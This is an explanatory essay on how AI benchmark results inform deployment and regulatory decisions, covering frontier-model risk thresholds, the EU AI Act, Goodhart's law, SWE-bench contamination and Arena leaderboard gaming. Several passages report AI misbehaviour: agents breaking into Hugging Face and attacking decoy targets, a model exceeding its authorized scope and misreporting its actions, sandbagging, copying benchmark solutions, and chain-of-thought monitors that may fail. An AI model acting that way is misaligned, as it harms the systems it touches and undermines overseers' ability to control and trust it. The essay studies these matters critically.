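The housing agency's losses are invented, so it could put a figure on each one. The people Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) made decisions less formally. All 19 were in the United States, and 16 were men. Each had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy, and they included a professor, a nurse and a venture capitalist. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, referrals and social media. The interviews, held in September 2024, can show how some practitioners used benchmarks, but not how common each practice was or whether it has lasted.

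All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A research scientist at a company described late nights when scores were lower than expected and the team tried to get another saved version of the model ready for release.

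It is reasonable to treat good and bad scores differently. Suppose a product needs five separate abilities, and a model has an independent 90% chance of having each one. Its chance of having all five is 59%. A test that confirms one ability raises that chance only to 66%, while a test that shows one is missing lowers it to zero.

One software developer, however, said he had never seen anyone launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. His account may be compatible with the others, since a low score can prompt an investigation whose findings then determine whether the product launches. Interviews record only what people say about their decisions, and someone who picked a model from a leaderboard may not want to admit it.

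Academic researchers were the most satisfied with benchmarks. They mostly wanted to claim that a new method beat an old one on a shared test, which is what the test measures. Product and policy staff needed to know whether a model was good enough for people to use, which a ranking alone can't show. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. Speech recognition was an exception, because the standard measure, the share of words a system gets wrong, is close to what users care about.

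Many of the product and policy staff therefore built their own tests, some with experts who wrote the questions and marking schemes. One chief technology officer's company used no automated tests and checked its model's output by hand, because the improvements it wanted were too subtle for a program to score. Interviewees in all three groups thought people should test models too, though many said this was expensive.

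### Buyers who run their own tests

Benchmarks began as a way to choose which computers to buy. Hardy and colleagues cite a history by Lewis and Crews that distinguishes public from private buyers. Public bodies rely heavily on standard tests because they have to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly. Private firms care more about profit and may choose a cheaper, less rigorous method of evaluation.

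A buyer that writes its own test needs a good standard for marking. Hardy and colleagues describe a study of five AI tools at a US hospital, none of which performed as well as their measured accuracy against experts' labels suggested. The scoring inference was weak because the experts' labels were taken as the truth. A hospital that tested the tools on its own patients but marked them against the same kind of labels could have been disappointed too.

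More recently, some companies tried Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes Deloitte Consulting's chief information officer as saying that the model caught 72% of known bugs in the firm's code reviews, compared with 56% for its predecessor, Opus 5. Opus 5.5 also raised fewer false alarms, even though it was on its lowest effort setting and Opus 5 was on high effort.

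This is the kind of test Hardy's interviewees wanted, since it measured the work Deloitte would use the model for. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of bugs. With 50, a 16-point lead could be luck, but with 500 that would be very unlikely. The test also counts only bugs that somebody had already found, so if a model spotted a new one, it might be counted as a false alarm.

A developer at the legal software company Clio gave a more enthusiastic account based on less measurement. He left Opus 5.5 to work overnight on six code repositories and reported that it stayed on task for over 18 hours and that its output needed little reworking. Launch coverage is unlikely to quote firms that disliked the product. Another buyer could copy Deloitte's method at modest cost, but has less reason to expect the same result.

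### Showing a danger and failing to rule it out

Developers face a harder problem when they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Suppose testers ask a model 20 times to break into a well-protected computer system. A single success without help shows that the model can do it, but 20 failures show much less, because the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 14%, and that bound applies only to attempts like the testers'. To rule out the danger, developers would also need to argue that the testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would.

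Many evaluations end between these two results. What happens then depends on who has to prove their case.

| What the tests establish | If others must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the dangerous capability | Add safeguards or don't release | Add safeguards or don't release |
| Neither | Release normally | Add safeguards or don't release |
| The model lacks the capability | Release normally | Release normally |

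Anthropic took on the burden of proof itself when it chose safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, a report on its tests and safeguards, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help with weapons to the degree covered by its AI Safety Level 3, so it released the model with that level's safeguards.

Anthropic has since changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles catastrophic risks. *Section 2*, a summary of a later system card, reports that the version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed particular thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single threshold leaves out, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what result would have changed the decision.

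### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic still uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

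Much of the reasoning relies on evaluation results for another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic had published three weeks earlier. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, far above the experts' average. It did poorly on a test of designing DNA that evades gene synthesis companies' screening, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens.

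These scores don't show that a beginner could make a weapon, and the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gained no clear advantage from mid-2025 models. But Anthropic doesn't require such proof before applying safeguards. It says nobody can be fully confident whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treats its recent models as if they had.

For CB-2, by contrast, Anthropic concludes despite some uncertainty that Mythos 5.1 falls short, because the model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that take expertise to catch. Experts rated its help with planning an attack on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights like those a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a 4 to any model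 Anthropic tested this way.

Another exercise is more relevant to CB-2, and its result is less reassuring. Five teams of biologists and language-model experts, two of which included plant disease specialists, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organizer that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise.

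The exercise suggests that a model can replace at least some expertise. However, five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, defending a crop is a different task from designing a weapon, and the specialists may not have been world leaders. The CB-2 conclusion also depends on who can catch the model's mistakes. The model can't replace the world's few leading specialists if only they can catch its mistakes, but a well-resourced team might manage without one if a competent biologist can do it.

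For Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues that the model's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and that it hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Repeating this kind of argument is risky because small differences can add up. If the threshold is 100 on some scale, one model is at 80, and each new release is 5 points above the last, the fifth release will be over the threshold even though it differs only modestly from the fourth. Checking for specific weaknesses, as Anthropic did, reduces this risk, and comparing each model with a fixed earlier one would reduce it further.

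Zvi Mowshowitz accepted a similar argument in *Claude Opus 5*, his review of that model's system card, provided somebody had confirmed that half the price and greater speed didn't change the answer. That condition is fair, since a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts. He objected more strongly that Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated (models had reached the top of the scale), which left Anthropic relying on impressions.

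The threshold has also changed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz points out that CB-2 used to cover any model that could significantly help threat actors, and now covers only one that could replace scarce experts. He calls this a weaker rule because fewer models will meet it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. A developer may have good reasons to reword a threshold, such as a better understanding of what holds attackers back. But readers can't treat "below CB-2" in 2026 as the same result as "below CB-2" under the older wording.

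### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework, with a threshold for cyber capability called Critical. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

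On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It based this on several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored all of the model's agent work for risky actions. It took these steps before showing that Astra was Critical, so the burden of proof was on anyone who wanted to continue as before.

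By 1 September, OpenAI had evidence that Astra could find and exploit software flaws. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

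The browser and operating system results are strong evidence that Astra can do dangerous things. The threshold requires "many" systems, and inferring that from these examples is the weakest step in the argument. OpenAI could accept this weakness because the conclusion led it to add safeguards. If the conclusion was wrong, the safeguards would mainly harm legitimate users by slowing or blocking their security work.

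A mistake in the opposite direction would be more serious, and OpenAI risked one when it concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the safeguards as a whole are sufficient.

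OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems on its own initiative. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and added decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Not seeing Astra attack a decoy is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI ran enough tests and that Astra would behave the same way outside them.

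OpenAI released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). One of the model's remaining protections is a monitor that reads its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can score better on alignment tests while its chain of thought becomes harder to monitor. The monitor would then be a weaker backup for when those tests are wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the system card saying that it had updated some of the alignment tests and given Astra's results on the new versions. Anyone comparing a later model with Astra needs to check which version produced each score.

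Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The evaluation wasn't the only cause of delay. OpenAI attributes a separate two-week pause in some of its training to the Hugging Face incident, and it did not restart a large training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The two companies had different models and evidence, so their different decisions don't show that either applied its rules more strictly.

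### The model OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what it had done. The model had improved in other ways. Jain said it was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

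These findings could be connected, because an agent that keeps trying has more chances to take an unauthorized action. OpenAI treated scope and honesty as guardrails, so greater persistence couldn't make up for failing them.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two unnamed safety evaluations. This resembles what Hardy's interviewees said about a fall in scores stopping a release. A rule that a new model must not do worse than the last one is easy to apply, but it makes the last model the standard. Even a small decline is a good reason to stop if GPT-6 Astra was only just acceptable, but if it was far safer than necessary, OpenAI gave up a useful product for little benefit. Outsiders can't tell which is true because OpenAI's public explanation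 included neither the scores nor the threshold for release.

Recent events probably affected the decision too. OpenAI's agents had been involved in several security incidents since July, and the company had just paused some training. A year earlier, the same results might have led to a release with extra monitoring. Even so, OpenAI gave the test results as its reason, and acting on them meant giving up a major launch it had planned for the following month.

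### How EU law classifies models

The European Union's main rule for identifying risky models can classify them by how much computation their training used, without requiring anyone to test them. Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

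A common estimate of training compute, in operations, is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would need 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. The same model trained on 17 trillion tokens would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and fall above it, though the two versions would probably perform almost identically.

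Training compute is therefore fairly clear to measure, but it is weak evidence of capability. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can be more capable than its own training compute suggests, and an old, inefficient model can be less capable. Compute still has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it before training begins, so the duties can apply from the start, and they can't lower the figure by making the model do badly on a test.

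Benchmarks matter more when the compute threshold misclassifies a model. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it has to make the case using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size and training data, benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. If a model is above the threshold, it is up to the developer to argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

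Annex XIII does not state what benchmark score would be enough. A fixed score would soon be out of date, because "most advanced" is a comparison with other models. Without one, the Commission has to make a new validity argument each time it relies on a benchmark, and developers can't be sure in advance how it will interpret their results.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the law. It asks them to ensure that their evaluations are internally and externally valid and reproducible. Testers should try as hard to bring out dangerous behaviour as people who might misuse the model would. Signatories should also define in advance what level of risk is acceptable,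 and go ahead only if the model's risk is below that level by a safety margin.

This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it also lets the developer write the standard it has to meet. The Code normally also asks for independent outside evaluators. One exception is for a model that is similarly safe to one the developer has already assessed. This exception relies on the same kind of comparison as Anthropic's argument from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5. Gradual drift can undermine such comparisons, so it could also reduce outside scrutiny.

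The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Before then, a developer with a weak evaluation mainly risked criticism. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

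### When the result made a difference

OpenAI would probably not have paused work on Astra in August, or shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, if the test results had been different. The effect of the CB-2 assessment of Opus 5.5 is less clear, because Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2 but still applied the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Those safeguards also restrict legitimate biology research, though organizations can apply for more access. Anthropic might have applied stricter safeguards if it had found that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2.

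Anthropic sometimes considers whether a result could change anything before running a test. For models that don't advance the frontier, it may leave out expensive studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It may also spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. Omitting a test saves money and is sound as long as Anthropic is right about what the test would find.

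Some evaluations appear to have supported a launch more than they informed it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) tells customers that outside evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It states that it didn't set out to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic says only that the outside findings are consistent with its own conclusion, and a customer who took METR's testing as approval of the model would be mistaken.

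The same announcement says Opus 5.5 scored best of any model so far on Anthropic's main alignment test. The system card adds that the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models evaluated when tested as an agent without production safeguards. Both statements can be true because the tests measure different behaviour. Buyers planning to give the model access to their systems need the refusal result at least as much as the alignment scores.

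Events outside the planned tests can matter more than the scores. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cyber evaluations. Mythos 5.1's score on Anthropic's main alignment test would have given little reason for the change, since it was better than Mythos 5's and only slightly worse than Opus 5's.

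A bad score can also have no effect. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are real weaknesses, but simulated targets would also have made a low score hard to trust. Anthropic would need a test with human participants, or at least a harder simulation, before it could learn much about the risk from either a high or a low score.

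## What happens to an evaluation once decisions depend on it

Suppose the housing agency writes its test into the contract and pays the vendor a bonus for each quarter that the chatbot gets at least 90% of the 300 archive questions right. The score was good evidence while the vendor had never seen the questions and had nothing to gain from doing well on them. A year later, the vendor knows the questions and has tuned the chatbot on them, so a score of 92% may be weak evidence of how well the chatbot answers the questions tenants are asking now.

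### Goodhart's and Campbell's observations

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation through the money supply. Each targeted the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account of the law's origin, the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that banks had targeted. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any statistical relationship found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and had only limited evidence for it.

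Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the law concerns regularities that are real, not due to chance, but that depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The agency's score did predict accuracy for tenants as long as the vendor had no bonus to earn.

Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which says "tend to", and the evidence fits his wording better. Developers competed on ImageNet for years, yet its ranking of classifiers still nearly matched the ranking Recht and colleagues got by testing them on new photographs.

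In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's wording covers only the damage to the measure. Campbell's example was a teaching scheme in Texarkana, where contractors earned more if their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, so the scores stopped showing what pupils had learned, and pupils spent lesson time on those answers. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test.

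### Three ways to raise a score

AI developers can raise a score by training towards the test, training on its questions, or publishing only their best results. They may train on the questions by accident, because public test questions end up in the web pages and code they collect as training data.

| Route | What changes | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards the test | The model improves at this kind of question, and perhaps at little else | A different test of the same ability |
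| Test questions in the training data (contamination) | The model can reproduce particular answers | New questions of the same kind |
| Selective publication | Only what readers see | A record of every attempt, or a new test of the published version |

Even a small leak of test questions can matter. If a fraction *c* of the questions have leaked and a chatbot gets all of those right, along with a fraction *a* of the others, it scores c + (1 − c)·a. With a quarter of the questions leaked and 84% accuracy on the rest, it scores 88%, the same as a rival that is really four points better.

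Publishing only the best of several scores can have an effect of similar size without any change to the chatbot. If a vendor tests ten equally good versions, each on its own random sample of 300 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 3.3 points too high.

Some decisions give developers a reason to want low scores instead. Under the EU AI Act, for example, a high score can help bring a model under stricter duties. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies of benchmarks, includes work showing that developers can make models underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A regulator therefore has to worry about scores that are too low as well as too high.

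### SWE-bench and its replacement

SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its problems from resolved bug reports in 12 open-source projects. Some of its hidden tests rejected correct patches. OpenAI therefore had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

The best models solved about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in early 2025 and 74.9% by that summer, but only 80.9% six months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the slowdown came from the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail that the problem description didn't give, such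 as the exact function name "get_annotation". In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. That is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models were already scoring 81%.

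Some models had inside knowledge of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Contamination could have caused that rise, but this doesn't prove that it did.

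OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or parts of the problem text word for word in some cases. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have given them away, so another model checked the strongest examples for leaks. The exercise shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but it didn't measure how many points each gained from this, so nobody can use it to correct the published scores.

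Only the contamination is an example of Goodhart's law. The faulty tests had been in the benchmark since 2024, but they did little harm while models solved half of the problems, because a model that scored 50% was still clearly better than one that scored 30%. They began to matter once models had solved most of the sound problems and differed mainly on the faulty ones.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. It had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher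 judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the total), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

These numbers imply that models were passing broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 passes were on tasks they considered broken. In about 69 tasks, the engineers mainly faulted tests that were too weak to catch an incomplete solution, which makes passing easy. Even if a model passed all of these, at least 36 passes were on tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading descriptions. A model could have passed some of those by correctly guessing a project's conventions, and others by finding the answer.

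The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' saved history. After it substituted another test, DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. A company that chose between the two by rank would have reversed its choice, although neither product had changed.

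Developers also quoted SWE-bench Verified scores when they launched models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would use the replacement on its public dashboard to ground discussions of AI safety. OpenAI says the evaluations it tracks inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't name a release that would have gone differently.

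Overly strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous mistake when a release committee is deciding on safeguards. Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, which is worse for a buyer. The scores were also weaker evidence for a buyer than they appeared, because maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed the tests.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The label is fair for comparisons between recent models, but the large gaps between models from 2024 and 2025 probably still reflect real progress.

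### Selective submission to a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, has no fixed questions to leak, because visitors type their own prompts and then vote between two unnamed models. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and the team began the study after a Cohere model seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

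Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the scores of the identical copies have overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that the company's first public response had also avoided this point.

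The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from testing ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena says these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

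Both could be right, because they measure different things. Suppose the true scores of a developer's ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the error in each measured score has a standard deviation of 10. The best measured score will be about 1.54 × √(20² + 10²), or 34 points, above the average version. About 7 of those points come from luck and will disappear with more votes, while the other 27 will remain because they reflect a real advantage in winning votes.

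Arena considers that advantage good because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if the best model is the one that visitors prefer. But a developer with one submission can't choose among versions, so the ranking partly reflects how many versions each company tried. A buyer who wants accurate advice also can't be sure that the version with the most votes is the most accurate.

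Developers can also use the site's data to train models for the ranking. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When Singh's team made Arena data 70% of a model's fine-tuning mix, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much in the live ranking. It is still good evidence that a model can improve at Arena-style prompts without improving much on other tasks.

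Arena denies favouring large companies. It says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test several versions if there is capacity. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release. This would correct a score that was high by luck, but would not remove the advantage of having many versions to choose from. Singh's team wants Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to a stated number of private versions, such as three at a time.

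### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick and Borsboom define validity differently, but contamination is a validity problem under both definitions. Theorists disagree about whether effects that don't change what a score means are also validity problems. For example, if Arena's votes accurately measured what visitors like and developers responded by making their models more flattering, the ranking would still be accurate, but people would get worse advice.

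Messick would include such effects in an overall judgment of validity, though he thought bad consequences count against a test mainly when they result from a flaw in it, such as leaving out part of the construct. The ranking might have that flaw if people read it as a measure of quality, because votes miss errors that visitors can't detect. Lorrie Shepard, an education researcher, argued in 1997 that validation had long covered the use of tests as well as their scores. In her view, validation therefore already included consequences, because nobody can judge a use without considering its effects.

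James Popham replied that same year that developers and users of tests should consider consequences, but that "validity" should be kept for the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores. An accurate inference stays accurate even if somebody acts on it badly. Borsboom's definition also excludes consequences, since they can't affect whether an attribute caused a score.

In a 1987 case described by Quanta Magazine, the leading AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods on a speech-recognition benchmark from the US defence research agency DARPA. The result helped bring on a long decline in AI funding. Popham could call the benchmark valid because it correctly showed which systems were better at the time, but Shepard would ask what funders used it for. If they used it to predict which research would eventually succeed, they needed evidence for that use, and a comparison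 of existing systems didn't provide it.

Popham's definition is easier to apply, because people can agree on what a score shows without first agreeing on whether its effects are good. But it can leave nobody responsible for monitoring those effects. If validity included consequences, a producer that promotes a test for some use would have to monitor how that use affects developers and the public. Under Popham's definition, the producer only has to show that the scores are accurate, so monitoring falls to users and regulators. Most users have too little information to do it. The housing agency can count its tenants' complaints, but it can't find out how many versions of a model a developer tried.

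In the SWE-bench case, OpenAI did the monitoring. It had made one of the tests and recommended the other, and it sells models that compete on both. To its credit, it exposed faults in its own work, but users can't count on a competitor to do this. Producers are best placed to watch for repeated submissions and suspicious jumps in scores, and users are best placed to watch for changes in their own results.

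### Remedies and their costs

Keeping the questions private makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents users from inspecting them. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, and mentions its own GDPval, where trained reviewers grade the results. Outsiders can check OpenAI's example of the "get_annotation" function because the problem and its tests are public. If the same fault were in a private test, readers would see only a lower score and might blame the model. The test's owner could let an independent reviewer examine the questions, but users would then have to trust the reviewer.

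A private test also becomes less private each time someone uses it. Singh and colleagues note that a developer that serves its own model to Arena receives every prompt visitors send to that model. A vendor that hosts the housing agency's chatbot likewise receives all 300 questions the first time officers run the test. The agency can forbid the vendor to keep them, but would find it hard to check whether the vendor complied.

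Renewal solves this by replacing the questions after use. The agency has a ready supply, since tenants send thousands of new questions every month. But changing the questions makes scores harder to compare over time. A rise from 84% on one random set of 300 to 88% on the next could well be luck. Repeating some old questions would make the comparison more precise, but the vendor may have trained on them. If the vendor still offers the old version, testing it on the new questions is better.

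With an expiry date, users would know when to stop relying on a result, but the date is hard to choose. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, while OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro lasted less than five, so a one-year limit would have been too early for the first and too late for the second. Once a result expires, users also have nothing to rely on until somebody produces a new one, and a buyer under pressure may accept the vendor's word instead.

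A producer could instead name the events that would make it withdraw support for a claim, such as a model passing tasks that should be impossible. It could deliberately include a few such tasks. If the agency's marking key gave arbitrary wrong answers to 20 questions, a chatbot that matched several of them would almost certainly have seen the key. The agency would have to leave those 20 questions out of the score and keep them secret, so a vendor checking its mark couldn't see the whole key.

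## Designing an evaluation for a particular decision

A buyer that has to replace its test questions can also reconsider what they test. The housing agency chose its 300 archive questions to check a vendor's claim of 94% accuracy. But the agency has to decide whether to let tenants use the chatbot without an officer reading the replies, and it might write a different test if it started from that decision. Several groups have proposed methods for choosing the tasks, scoring and pass mark based on a decision like this.

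### Evidence-centred design

The oldest of these methods, evidence-centred design, comes from educational testing. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed it at the Educational Testing Service around 2000. The designer first decides what claim the test should support, then what behaviour would be evidence for that claim, and then what task would bring out that behaviour.

Suppose the agency wants to claim that the chatbot recognizes when an answer depends on a fact the tenant hasn't given. The chatbot would show this by asking for the fact before stating an amount. The task therefore has to be a conversation rather than a single archive question, with someone playing a tenant who has a lodger but mentions him only if asked.

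Writing down the behaviour also helps the designer notice rival explanations. A chatbot that asks everyone about lodgers would pass all of these conversations without recognizing when lodgers matter. The agency would therefore add conversations in which the household makes no difference, such as one about where to send a form. If the chatbot asks about lodgers in 90% of the conversations where they matter and 85% of those where they don't, it mostly asks regardless of whether they matter.

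Mislevy and his colleagues also separate the rules for scoring each performance from the model that combines the scores. The chatbot could earn one mark for asking about the lodger and another for using the answer correctly. Adding the marks would suit a developer looking for weaknesses, but the agency should require both marks, because asking about the lodger doesn't help a tenant who is then given the wrong amount.

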